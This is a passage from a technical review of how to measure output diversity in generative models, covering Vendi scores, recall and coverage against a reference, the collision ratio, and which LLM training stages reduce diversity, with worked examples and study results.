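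A Gaussian kernel has no such finite set of dimensions, so exact calculation is impractical beyond about 20,000 outputs. In *Do Vendi Scores Converge with Finite Samples?*, Ospanov and Farnia (2024) tested whether 20,000 outputs are enough for the score to settle. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the score had nearly settled by 5,000 images with cosine similarity on 768-dimensional embeddings, but it was still rising at 20,000 with a Gaussian kernel. The order-2 score nearly settled before 10,000 images with either kernel, and Ospanov and Farnia prove that it converges for every kernel that gives identical outputs a similarity of 1.

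For the ordinary score, Ospanov and Farnia propose truncation, which keeps the t largest eigenvalues, adds an equal share of the discarded total to each, and computes the score as usual. In the example with 16 outputs at a similarity of 0.8, keeping four eigenvalues changes their values to 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05, and the score drops from 2.7 to 1.8. Ospanov and Farnia prove that a sample size proportional to t is enough to estimate the truncated score for any kernel.

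The guarantee applies to the truncated score of the full distribution, which can be well below the untruncated score. Two truncated scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same t. Truncation helps with pooled samples of many thousands of outputs, but with a few dozen outputs per prompt it mostly discards information.

### Separating the prompts from the model

A pooled set of outputs from many prompts can vary because the prompts differ or because the model varies its answers. Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Vendi Score*, separate these two sources with a second similarity matrix, computed from the prompts. They multiply the output and prompt matrices entry by entry, so that two outputs count as similar only if their prompts are similar too. With H for the entropy of a matrix's eigenvalues after division by n,

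Conditional Vendi = exp(H(outputs × prompts) − H(prompts))

The ordinary Vendi score of the pooled outputs is the product of the Conditional-Vendi score, which reflects how varied the outputs are for a given prompt, and the Information-Vendi score, which reflects how closely the outputs track the prompts. A tuned model that follows its prompts more closely could therefore keep the same pooled score while giving less varied answers to each prompt.

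Jalali, Ospanov and colleagues tested the scores on pictures of up to ten kinds of animal, generated with Stable Diffusion XL, an open image model. One set of prompts named the kind of animal, and the other used only the words "an animal". The ordinary score rose with the number of kinds for both sets, but the conditional score rose clearly only when the prompts didn't specify the kind.

They also generated 20,000 short stories with Llama 2 at each of four temperatures. The conditional score increased at every step, as it should, but only from 45.4 at temperature 0.4 to 49.6 at temperature 1.3. A 9% rise over such a wide range suggests that the score may respond weakly to real changes in variety.

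The conditional score is informative only when there are several outputs for the same or similar prompts. If the prompts are unrelated and each has one output, the score equals 1 regardless of what the model produces. If the prompts are unrelated and each has the same number of outputs, it equals the geometric mean of the Vendi scores for each prompt. Researchers who can sample repeatedly can therefore compute a Vendi score for each prompt and average them, as Karouzos and colleagues do for Olmo 3. The conditional score is more useful for existing collections, such as chat logs, where each prompt has one answer but many prompts are similar.

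It also needs far more data than the ordinary score. For two encoders with 512 dimensions each, the combined matrix has about 262,000 dimensions. In tests on image prompts, the untruncated score had not stabilised by 25,000 samples, while a version truncated at t = 10,000 stabilised at about 15,000.

### Comparing two checkpoints

The Vendi score needs no human-written answers or other reference data, so researchers can compute it for any two checkpoints they can sample from. It can show that a tuned model's outputs are more alike than the reference model's, but not whether they are less varied than people's. Like entropy, it does not depend on which answers the model gives, so detecting lost answers requires a measure such as recall, which compares the outputs with a reference distribution.

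The score also does not measure quality. Friedman and Dieng warn that random noise can score high, and off-topic answers raise a reference model's score in the same way. If the reference model gives nine acceptable answers out of 16 and the tuned model gives 15, it is fairer to compare the score of those nine with the scores of random sets of nine from the tuned model's 15. Scoring all the acceptable answers would favour the tuned model because its sample would be larger.

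Very small differences in Vendi score mean little, because the score doesn't always rise with diversity. In *Measuring Diversity*, Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024) give an example where one of three outputs moves further from the other two, yet the score falls from 1.941 to 1.916. The eigenvalues measure spread along axes, and vectors that point in opposite directions share an axis. In another of their examples, the order-2 score rises from 1.76 to 1.79 when one output becomes a copy of its neighbour. *Challenges of Generating Structurally Diverse Graphs* (2024) gives two more examples of similar faults in the ordinary score. All four change the score by less than 3%, so they matter little when it falls by half, but they can reverse the ranking of two nearly equal models.

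A report of a Vendi comparison should include:

- the encoder, kernel, bandwidth and order, which must be the same for both checkpoints
- the number of outputs per prompt, the sampling settings and the typical output length
- the method of averaging over prompts, with error bars based on the variation between prompts
- the scores of sets with known content, such as one idea reworded and all ideas different
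- the results with a second encoder and with order 2
- the share of acceptable outputs, and the score for acceptable outputs alone at equal sample sizes
- the value of t, if the score is truncated

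## Measuring recall and coverage against a reference

Entropy and the Vendi score don't measure which answers a model gives, so they can stay the same while the model loses answers that users want. If a model with four equally common metaphors for time replaces three of them with new ones, its effective number of metaphors is still 4. Recall and coverage can detect the loss because they compare the outputs with a reference distribution, which represents the variety the outputs ought to have.

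*Beyond the Dirac Delta* reports a case in which a model's diversity score rose even though its new images missed part of the reference set. CADS, a sampling method that adds noise to the prompt's embedding, raised the Vendi score of the image model Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 79.0 to 83.2, but the images made with CADS covered only 66% of those the model had produced without it.

### Precision and recall

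That 66% is a recall figure. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (Sajjadi, Bachem and colleagues, 2018) introduced precision and recall for generative models because the usual single scores don't separate poor quality from missing variety. The paper compared two generators of handwritten digits with similar scores on the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of the gap between generated and real images. One drew realistic digits but only some of the ten, while the other drew poor digits that seemed to include all ten.

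Precision is the share of the model's outputs that the reference distribution could have produced. Recall is the share of the reference distribution that the model could have produced. If the reference has two equally common kinds of output and the model makes only one of them, precision is 100% and recall is 50%.

Researchers have only samples, so they must estimate which outputs each distribution could produce. The usual method comes from Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models*:

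1. Take equally many outputs from the reference and the model, and embed them all.
2. Around each reference output, draw a ball that just reaches its k-th nearest neighbour among the other reference outputs.
3. Do the same for the model's outputs, using only the model's outputs as neighbours.
4. Precision is the share of model outputs that lie inside at least one reference ball.
5. Recall is the share of reference outputs that lie inside at least one model ball.

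Here is an example in two dimensions with k = 1. The reference model gives two river metaphors, at (1, 0) and (1, 2), and two thief metaphors, at (10, 0) and (10, 2). The tuned model gives four river metaphors, at (0, 0), (2, 0), (0, 2) and (2, 2). Every output's nearest neighbour in its own set is 2 away, so every ball has a radius of 2.

Each tuned output is 1 away from a reference river metaphor, so all four lie inside a reference ball and precision is 100%. Both reference river metaphors lie inside tuned balls, but the thief metaphors are at least 8 away from any tuned output, so recall is 50%.

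### Outliers, density and coverage

One strange output can hide this loss. Suppose the tuned model's fourth answer is not a metaphor and lands at (10, 12). Its nearest neighbour is about 14 away, so its ball is large enough to contain both thief metaphors. Recall rises to 100%, although the tuned model still never compares time to a thief.

Naeem, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Fidelity and Diversity Metrics for Generative Models*, avoid the problem by drawing balls only around the reference outputs, which usually include fewer outliers. Their replacement for recall is coverage, the share of reference balls that contain at least one model output. Their replacement for precision is density:

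density = (total number of times a model output falls inside a reference ball) / (k · number of model outputs)

Density gives more credit to outputs in crowded parts of the reference, and it can exceed 1. In the example, the measures are:

| Tuned outputs | Precision | Recall | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four river metaphors | 100% | 50% | 1.00 | 50% |
| Three river metaphors and the outlier | 75% | 100% | 0.75 | 50% |

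Naeem and colleagues found the same effect in generated images of faces and bedrooms. Adding the oddest images to the sample raised recall by more than 11% for faces and more than 15% for bedrooms, but raised coverage by less than 2%.

### When answers become rare but do not vanish

Preference fine-tuning often makes an answer rare without removing it. Recall, strictly defined, would not fall in that case, because the optimal model keeps some probability on everything the reference model could produce. The nearest-neighbour estimate of recall can also miss large shifts in probability. Naeem and colleagues started with ten equally common clusters and gradually moved the model's probability onto one. Estimated recall did not fall until that cluster held 90% of the outputs, whereas coverage fell gradually.

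Suppose the reference model splits its answers 50/50 between rivers and thieves and the tuned model splits them 90/10, with the same variety of wording within each metaphor. Recall hardly changes in a large sample, because the balls around the tuned model's remaining thief answers grow to fill the gaps. Coverage with k = 5 falls from 0.97 to about 0.80. This drop understates the change, because one tuned output is enough to cover a reference ball that would normally contain about five.

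Salvy, Talbot and Thirion (2025), in *Enhanced Generative Model Evaluation with Clipped Density and Coverage*, instead count the model outputs in each reference ball and give a ball full credit only if it contains at least k. They then rescale the result, called Clipped Coverage, so that a score of 0.7 matches a sample in which 70% of outputs come from the reference distribution and 30% are useless. Clipped Coverage is about 0.62 in the 90/10 example.

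That is close to the overlap between the two distributions, which is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6. Sajjadi and colleagues' original method included this overlap as one point on a curve of precision against recall. They estimated the curve by sorting the embeddings into 20 clusters and comparing how many outputs of each kind were in each cluster. However, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues found that the method gave the lowest precision to a set of high-quality but very similar faces, possibly because many generated faces were packed into clusters with no real ones.

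### Sample size, dimension and encoder

The highest score a model can reach depends on the settings. If the model and the reference are identical, expected coverage in large samples is 1 − 1/2ᵏ, whatever the data. Naeem and colleagues used this formula to choose k = 5 with 10,000 outputs from each side. Recall has no such formula, and it was only 0.67 when they compared two samples from the same 64-dimensional distribution.

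Kynkäänniemi and colleagues used 50,000 images and k = 3, while *Beyond the Dirac Delta* used 1,600 images and k = 10. Larger values of k enlarge the nearest-neighbour balls and raise recall, so figures from different studies are not comparable. Measuring recall between the reference and a second, independent sample from the same source gives a ceiling to compare the model's score with.

Small samples cause a further problem when measuring within-prompt diversity. With 16 answers on each side and k = 3, expected coverage for identical models is still 0.90. But if only three of the 16 reference answers express some idea, each has only two neighbours that share it, so its ball, which extends to the third-nearest neighbour, must reach an answer expressing another idea. The tuned model's answers expressing that other idea can then cover the ball even if the model has dropped the rare one. With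 only a few dozen answers, it is safer to label the ideas and count which have disappeared.

High dimensions distort both recall and coverage. In *Emergent Asymmetry of Precision and Recall for Measuring Fidelity and Diversity*, Khayatkhoei and AbdAlmageed (2023) placed the reference outputs on the surface of a sphere and the model's outputs on a smaller or larger sphere with the same centre. In two dimensions, recall is high only when the spheres nearly coincide. In many dimensions, recall drops to zero when the model's sphere is slightly smaller than the reference sphere, yet stays near 1 when it is much larger. Coverage errs in the opposite direction.

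Symmetric recall is the lower of recall and coverage. It prevents a model whose outputs are far from the reference set from scoring well, but a low score doesn't necessarily mean that the model has stopped producing some kinds of output. If fine-tuning gives every image the same glossy finish, all of them may fall outside the balls around the reference images, even though their subjects and layouts are as varied as before.

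The encoder can also produce misleadingly low scores on material unlike its training data. Naeem and colleagues tested generated recordings of spoken digits, converted to spectrograms. The recordings included a variety of digits, but coverage was 0.02 with an encoder trained on photographs and 0.65 with an untrained one. For ordinary images, Salvy and colleagues use the newer encoder DINOv2.

Räisä, van Breugel and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, tested six pairs of such measures on artificial data with known differences. Every measure failed many of the tests, often because it did not approach 0 or 1 when it should have. Salvy and colleagues designed Clipped Coverage partly in response and report that it does well on the same tests. For the older measures, the difference between two checkpoints scored under identical settings is more trustworthy than either score alone.

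### Recall for text

In *Exploring Precision and Recall to assess the quality and diversity of LLMs*, Le Bronnec, Verine and colleagues (2024) adapted the nearest-neighbour method to text. They embedded each passage with the language model GPT-2 Large and reduced the number of dimensions, keeping 90% of the variance. They set k = 4 and used 4,000 passages because the scores levelled off at about 3,000.

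In one test, models continued ten-word openings from web pages, and the real pages served as the reference. Chat models had higher precision and lower recall than the pretrained models they came from. This difference combines the effects of supervised and preference training.

When models wrote Wikipedia-style biographies, putting more example biographies in the prompt raised the chat models' recall, up to a plateau. Recall measured on default outputs can therefore fall even when the model can still produce some of the missing kinds of text.

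Le Bronnec and colleagues found that recall correlated positively with diversity ratings from GPT-3.5, but they did not collect human ratings. Their method also pools all the prompts, so a reference passage counts as recalled if any model output resembles it, even one written for a different prompt. This makes pooled recall a poor measure of how diverse the outputs for a single prompt are.

### Choosing the reference

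Le Bronnec and colleagues also compared models on 50 creative writing prompts. With Llama-2 70B Chat as the reference, Mistral 7B Instruct had a precision of 0.99 and a recall of 0.83. With Mistral as the reference, Llama had a precision of 0.82 and a recall of 0.98. The same two sets of texts therefore show either a lack of variety in Mistral or a lack of precision in Llama, depending on which model is the reference.

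For preference fine-tuning, there are three main choices:

| Reference | What a recall of 80% means | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Real images or text | The model can approximate 80% of the real examples | Real data include material that developers want to exclude |
| The model before tuning | The tuned model can approximate 80% of the earlier outputs | The earlier model's mistakes count as variety worth keeping |
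| Human answers to the same prompts | The model can approximate 80% of what these people wrote | Answers are scarce and depend on who wrote them |

The model before tuning is the natural reference for measuring lost diversity, because comparing the two models isolates what tuning changed. Removing the original model's unacceptable outputs first keeps recall from falling just because the tuned model makes fewer mistakes. This reference cannot show whether the original model's outputs had the right variety, and good answers that only the tuned model gives lower its precision without raising its recall.

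*Beyond the Dirac Delta* measures recall for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium against images from the untuned model. After GRPO training on the preference model PickScore, the Vendi score fell by half, from 72.7 to 36.2, while recall fell from 1 to 0.07. The drop in recall probably overstates the loss of variety. The untuned model's recall of exactly 1 suggests that the researchers compared its images with themselves, and a fresh set would have scored lower. A change of style shared by all the tuned images would also have lowered recall without making them less varied.

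When the reference is real data or human answers, even the untuned model will usually fall short of full recall, so the useful result is the change in recall between checkpoints. Le Bronnec and colleagues also suggest calculating recall separately for groups within the reference, such as texts about women or ethnic minorities. If a group makes up 10% of the reference, the model could lose all of that group's examples while overall recall fell by only ten percentage points.

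### The collision ratio

Human survey answers fall into fixed categories, so comparing them with a model's answers requires no encoder or balls. Skobelev and colleagues start from the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match:

C(p) = Σ pᵢ²

The collision ratio divides the model's collision probability by the target population's:

R = C(model) / C(population)

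The inverse of C is the version of the effective number of answers that gives rare answers less weight, so R = 2 means the model has half as many effective answers as the population.

| Population | Model | Collision ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 60% A, 40% B | 98% A, 2% B | 1.85 |
| 60% A, 40% B | 40% A, 60% B | 1.00 |
| 95% A, 5% B | 60% A, 40% B | 0.57 |

A ratio below 1 means the model's answers are too varied, because they agree with each other less often than people's do. In the last row, almost everyone chooses A, but the model often chooses B. In the middle row, the ratio is 1 even though the model has swapped the majority and minority answers, so a ratio of 1 does not guarantee the right answers.

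For outputs that rarely match exactly, Skobelev and colleagues replace the chance of a match with the average similarity of two outputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For either version, they prove that

|C(population) − C(model)| ≤ √KL(population ‖ model)

The proof uses the fact that both collision measures are averages, over pairs of answers, of a similarity between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most the total variation distance between the two distributions of pairs. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to the square root of half the KL divergence between these distributions. Because the answers in each pair are independent, this divergence is twice the divergence for single answers, so the measures differ by at most the square root of the single-answer divergence.

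This is a forward KL divergence, unlike the usual penalty in RLHF. It equals the model's supervised training loss on the whole population minus the lowest possible loss. If supervised fine-tuning reduces it to 0.01 nats, the collision probabilities can differ by at most 0.1. The bound is of little use for long texts, because the divergence adds up over tokens. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token over 100 tokens gives a bound of 1, which is already the largest possible difference between two probabilities.

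With little training data, the error can go in either direction. If b is the average error in the model's probabilities over many training runs, the expected difference in collision probability is

variance between runs + Σ bᵢ² + 2Σ pᵢbᵢ

The variance and squared-error terms make the model more repetitive. The last term is negative when the model tends to underestimate common answers, and it can outweigh the other two. Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on artificial languages and observed both too little and too much variety.

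### Surveys and programs

They then fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on human answers to the US General Social Survey, the American National Election Studies and the World Values Survey. Each prompt gave a demographic group, a question and its answer options. The researchers compared the model's probabilities for the options with the share of respondent pairs in that group who gave the same answer. They included only groups with at least 60 answers to the question.

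Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median collision ratios between 1.6 and 2.9 across the surveys. Qwen3.5-2B was already between 0.99 and 1.10. The medians for the General Social Survey were:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Highest at any training size | With the most data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 | 1.95 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 | 2.19 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.61 | 1.18 | 1.00 |
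| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.99 | 2.22 | 0.99 |

A small dataset can do harm, as with Qwen3.5-2B, whose ratio more than doubled before it recovered. Beyond roughly 3,000 examples, every model's median was within 10% of 1 on every survey. With the most data, the medians were between 1.01 and 1.05 even when Skobelev and colleagues compared the models with respondents held out of training.

The models also became more accurate about which answers people choose. The median total variation distance from the human answers fell from 0.32–0.76, depending on the model and survey, to 0.06–0.11. The improvement in the collision ratio therefore did not come from spreading probability over the wrong options.

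For programming problems, they used accepted human solutions from the CodeNet dataset as the reference. They converted each program to a tree that ignores comments, formatting and variable names, and based similarity on the number of edits needed to turn one tree into another. Median ratios before fine-tuning ranged from 0.74 to 1.64. Both Qwen models were more varied than the human programmers and both Gemma models were less varied, and all four ratios moved towards 1 after fine-tuning. The starting ratios are less certain than the survey ratios because they cover only programs that Python could parse, which left 986 of 2,647 problems for one model.

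These experiments show that supervised training on enough answers from a target population can correct a model's diversity in either direction. They do not show that more preference data would do the same. For a preference-tuned model, Skobelev and colleagues split the difference from the population into two parts:

C(tuned) − C(population) = [C(tuned) − C(optimum)] + [C(optimum) − C(population)]

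More data can shrink the first part by bringing the model closer to the objective's optimum, but the second part remains if that optimum differs from the population. In the earlier 60/40 example, the optimum at β = 0.1 has a collision ratio of about 1.86 no matter how many raters supply preferences. Skobelev and colleagues derive the split but do not measure either part in a preference-tuned model. They note that the size and direction of the second part depend on the reward, the reference model and the target population.

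## Locating the loss in language models

Measuring the diversity of a language model's answers after each training stage shows which stage made them more alike. Early comparisons suggested that it was preference fine-tuning. Later ones found that supervised fine-tuning can reduce diversity as much or more, and that which stage reduces it most depends on the training data and the task.

### Early comparisons of training stages

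Kirk and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B, an early open model from Meta, to summarise Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with PPO. They measured variety of wording, embedding distance between summaries, and logical diversity, which rises when sentences from different summaries contradict each other and falls when they imply each other. When the models summarised the same post repeatedly, the PPO model had much less variety of wording and much lower embedding distance than the SFT model, but logical diversity did not differ meaningfully. Across summaries of different posts, the fall in diversity was much smaller.

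They also used the reward model without PPO, to pick the best of 16 summaries from the SFT model. Across posts, the chosen summaries were at least as varied as the SFT model's ordinary output, measured by wording and by embedding distance. The reward model's preferences therefore cannot explain the whole loss of diversity across posts, and something in the PPO training must have added to it.

The study's initial experiments on chat-style models trained with a similar recipe found no meaningful difference in diversity between SFT and PPO. The researchers suspect the measures are the problem, because they suit outputs of about a sentence and these answers were longer, especially after PPO. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the study has evidence of narrowing only on summaries.

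The other odd result is that when Kirk and colleagues raised the KL penalty coefficient β, within-prompt diversity fell further, and so did performance. In theory, a strong enough penalty should restore the SFT model's diversity, so either they did not raise β far enough or training ended some way from the optimum.

Kirk and colleagues used the SFT model as their starting point, so they could not measure what SFT itself had removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* examined each step of a typical pipeline in a controlled series of models. It reports that supervised and reward-based training affect the spread of next-token predictions differently from the variety of finished texts, so the stage that appears responsible for the loss can depend on which of the two a researcher measures.

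By 2026, studies had attributed the loss of diversity to nearly every training stage. Karouzos and colleagues list studies that trace it to the reward step for creative tasks, to DPO for stories and to SFT for reasoning. Because those studies used different models and training data, none of them could show whether the method or the data caused the loss.

### Thirteen checkpoints of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues measured output diversity in 13 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. The checkpoints were the base model, three stages each of the Think and Instruct lines, and six "RL-Zero" models, which go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from summaries and code to stories and contested questions, and used Kirk and colleagues' three kinds of measure plus the Vendi score.

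The table gives the average change in embedding distance at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

DPO is the only preference stage here, since the last stage of both lines rewards checkable correctness. On these figures, preference fine-tuning removed 4% of the base model's diversity in Think and 23% in Instruct. That is about a tenth of the diversity Think still had when DPO began, and a little over a third of what Instruct had. Someone who compared only the base model with the finished Think model would have seen a 62% loss and might well have attributed it to preference fine-tuning.

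The Vendi score fell from about 3.4 for the base model to about 1.8 for the finished models. It uses the same embeddings as the distance, so it is a more readable version of the same result, not independent evidence.

Wording often became more varied even as content became more similar. On story prompts, the score for distinct words and phrases rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the finished Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Part of the rise comes from sampling the base model at a low temperature, but at its recommended settings the base model still scored only 0.36. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, however, the wording score fell from 0.45 to 0.32.

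The averages also hide how much the location of the loss varies between tasks. Think lost most of its diversity at SFT on every task, but Instruct had no single weak point:

| Task | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (writing Python functions) | −73 | −4 | 0 | 23% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news summaries) | −20 | −53 | −1 | 26% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | −39 | +21 | −37 | 45% |

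On GSM8K, DPO made the answers more varied, and reinforcement learning then took away more than DPO had added.

RL-Zero seems to be the exception that kept its diversity, even without a KL penalty, probably because training changed the models little. Their quality stayed close to the base model's. They scored 50% to 61% on GSM8K, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think, and a language model acting as judge preferred their stories to the base model's only about half the time.

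Karouzos and colleagues also rank the RL-Zero models by type of reward. The model rewarded for following instructions retained 99% of the base model's diversity, and the one rewarded for working code retained 88%. The researchers interpret this as a sign that more specific rewards reduce diversity more. Much of the gap comes from a single task, predicting the output of programs, on which the instruction-following model's answers were twice as varied as the base model's. Without that task, the two models retained about 93% and 89%.

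### How far the training data explains it

Think and Instruct went through the same sequence of training methods but lost their diversity at different stages, which Karouzos and colleagues attribute to the data. Think's SFT stage used about 2.3 million reasoning traces written by two models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Instruct's used about 2.2 million examples from a wider set of sources, including three generations of GPT models. A model that imitates two similar teachers learns a narrow range of answers, which leaves little diversity for DPO to remove. DPO can remove more from a model that learned from more teachers.

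The explanation is plausible, but the comparison behind it does not isolate the effect of the number of teachers. Instruct's SFT stage started from Think's SFT checkpoint, so the "−38" in the table combines a fall from 100% to 38% of the base model's diversity with a later rise to 62%. Further supervised training restored a good part of the diversity that earlier supervised training had removed. Besides differing in the number of teachers, the Instruct data dropped the reasoning traces and added examples of calling external tools, and no checkpoint shows how that data would have affected the base model directly.

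The two DPO stages also used different preference data, but Karouzos and colleagues think the starting point matters more. Training Instruct's SFT checkpoint on Think's DPO data would test that.

Temperature affects the size of the losses more than where they occur. Karouzos and colleagues measured an average embedding distance of 0.37 for the base model at its recommended settings and 0.32 at temperature 0.6, a small difference next to a 62% loss. But they checked only the base model, and the losses might well be smaller if every checkpoint were run at temperature 1.

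Reasoning before answering could itself make Think's answers more alike. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues gave the Think models an empty reasoning section, so that they had to answer at once. They conclude that no task regained diversity. That holds for most of the 15 tasks, but their own results for summaries contradict it:

| Summaries of | Base | Think | Think without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
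| Reddit posts | 0.35 | 0.16 | 0.32 |
| CNN/DailyMail news | 0.28 | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| BBC news (XSum) | 0.45 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

The summaries also became much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, the share that the judge preferred to a reference summary fell from 98% to 50%. Some of the regained variety may therefore come from mistakes, and summaries have no answer key to separate mistakes from valid differences. For mathematics, code and most open-ended prompts, the narrowing remains when the reasoning is removed, which supports Karouzos and colleagues' view that it is in the trained weights.

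Experiments that vary only the teachers give better evidence about the data. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on twelve solutions per prompt, from either twelve teachers or one. After the same kind of reinforcement learning, the model with twelve teachers did better on logic puzzles and mathematics tests. Even with a single teacher, choosing solutions that used different approaches helped. The study measured success at solving problems, not variety itself. In *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, Schaffelder and Gatt measured the spread of outputs directly and found that synthetic training data from diverse sources can reduce its collapse.

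More teachers may not prevent the eventual loss. Think and Instruct ended at 38% and 34%, despite their different data. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the data determine when and how sharply a model loses diversity but not how much remains at the end, and that preserving more probably requires a different training objective. However, the two model lines share a base model and an SFT checkpoint, so they are weak evidence for a general lower limit on diversity.

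### Errors removed and correct answers narrowed

Some of the lost variety consisted of mistakes. To separate this from a loss of variety among correct answers, Karouzos and colleagues looked at prompts from six tasks where at least two of the 16 answers were correct. They compared how much the embedding distance fell among all 16 answers with how much it fell among only the correct ones.

| Task | All answers, base → Think | Correct answers, base → Think | Share of the fall that remains |
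|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 → 0.196 | 0.333 → 0.187 | 95% |
| MBPP | 0.291 → 0.089 | 0.196 → 0.064 | 65% |

IFEval tests instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit, and MBPP is a set of short Python problems. The last column divides the fall among correct answers by the fall among all answers. For Instruct, the same division gives 91% for IFEval and 62% for MBPP. In their text, however, Karouzos and colleagues report genuine shares of 83% and 38%, which do not match the averages in their table. In both versions, nearly all of the IFEval loss is real narrowing. For MBPP, the versions differ on whether most of the loss is narrowing or error removal, so neither MBPP figure is strong evidence.

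HumanEval is at the low end, with less than 10% of its loss counted as narrowing. But the base model seldom solved a HumanEval problem more than once in 16 attempts, so the diversity of its correct answers could be measured only on the few problems that were easy for it. Easy problems tend to have one obvious solution. The comparison leaves out the base model's variety on harder problems, so the true amount of narrowing could be larger.

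The Vendi score also tends to rise with the number of correct answers. On GSM8K, the base model scored 1.7 with about 8.5 correct answers per prompt, and Think scored 1.3 with about 15, so comparing equal numbers of correct answers would widen the gap.

Variety among correct answers is useful in majority voting, where a system samples several answers and returns the most common one. Karouzos and colleagues compared an RL-Zero model with Think run without its reasoning. Both answered about 49% of algebra problems correctly on a single attempt, but the RL-Zero model's correct answers were about twice as far apart. Voting over 16 answers raised the RL-Zero model's accuracy by 15 percentage points and Think's by 7.

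### Counting distinct usable answers

A user who wants several different programs needs distinct ones that work, and a more repetitive model can produce more of them. Suppose 32 attempts by an SFT model produce eight working programs, all different, while 32 attempts by a preference-tuned model produce 24 working programs of twelve kinds. The tuned model repeats itself more but still gives the user four more distinct working programs.

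Shypula, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, found this pattern in models built on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1. They wrote 108 open-ended programming tasks that specify the form of the input but not what the program should do with it, and sampled 32 programs for each task. A program was valid if it ran without errors and returned something on every test input. Two valid programs counted as the same if they returned identical outputs. They also collected stories for 100 prompts and used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the stories' quality and similarity.

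The table compares preference-tuned models with SFT models from the same families. Each number is the difference in means divided by the standard deviation. A positive number means the preference-tuned models scored higher, and an absolute value above 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

| Measure | Programs | Stories |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding distance (programs) or judged difference (stories), ignoring quality | −1.86 | −2.39 |
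| Diversity adjusted for quality | +0.77 | +1.54 |
| Diversity among valid programs only | −1.31 | not tested |

Most of the gain on programs came from reinforcement learning. DPO alone had a small advantage over SFT that was not statistically significant.

One of Shypula and colleagues' formulas probably overstates the diversity of the tuned models. It averages over pairs of programs and counts a valid program and an invalid one as different. A model that returns 16 broken programs and 16 copies of one working program would score 0.52 out of 1, despite producing only one distinct working program. If most of a model's programs fail, increasing the share that run can therefore raise the score without adding any new distinct programs. Their other formula, which divides the number of distinct valid programs by the number of attempts, does not have this fault.

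The results still agree with the Olmo 3 study where the two overlap. In both, tuned models give more acceptable answers, and those answers are more alike. Shypula and colleagues, like Karouzos and colleagues, found that preference tuning made the wording of stories more varied. A quality-adjusted score is useful for choosing a model for a given number of attempts, but it cannot measure diversity cost, because a gain in quality can cancel a real loss of variety.

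### Tasks that require unpredictability

Some tasks are judged by how varied the answers are. In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 answers from each. The base models' answers were spread fairly evenly. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and Meta's own chat version gave it most of the time. Since 7 was also the base models' most common answer, tuning seems to have amplified an existing preference.

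When the models wrote ten random numbers in a row, the tuned ones usually avoided repeats, whereas a truly random sequence of ten typically contains about three. The tuned models' sequences looked evenly spread because they avoided repeats, so a count of distinct numbers would have scored them higher than truly random sequences.

West and Potts then had the models play games against a program that could read their move probabilities and always chose the best reply to their most likely move. The safe strategy is to make each move a third of the time in rock paper scissors and to pick every hiding place equally often in hide and seek. The table gives the percentage of rounds the 70-billion-parameter models won minus the percentage they lost. The tuned versions come from Tulu 3, an open post-training recipe that applies SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning.

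| Model | Rock paper scissors | Hide and seek |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly random play | 0 | 71 |
| Base | −15 | 51 |
| After SFT | −21 | 6 |
| After DPO | −34 | −30 |
| After reinforcement learning | −34 | −34 |

The largest loss came from SFT in hide and seek and from DPO in rock paper scissors, and the smaller 8-billion-parameter models showed the same pattern. Both games used the same checkpoints, trained on the same data, so where the loss appears must depend on the task as well as on any effect of the data's composition. Part of the drop between the base model and SFT may come from the prompt format, which West and Potts adapted to each model. The prompt format is less likely to explain the drop between SFT and DPO.

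In a small contest judged by people, base models also wrote the most original poems, while the tuned models' poems were more pleasant. Originality differs from within-prompt diversity, since a model could write the same original poem repeatedly.

### Success over many attempts

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers to a problem is correct, averaged over problems. Researchers usually draw n answers, with n at least k, count the c correct ones, and estimate it for each problem as

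pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible sets of k answers that contain no correct one. With 2 correct answers out of 16, pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%.

Comparing pass@1 with pass@k for a large k separates how reliably a model solves problems from how many it can solve at all. Suppose a base model solves every problem on 5% of its attempts, while a tuned model solves 70% of the problems on 60% of its attempts and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the tuned model solves 42% of the problems and the base model solves 5%. With 64 attempts, the tuned model solves 70% and the base model solves 96%.

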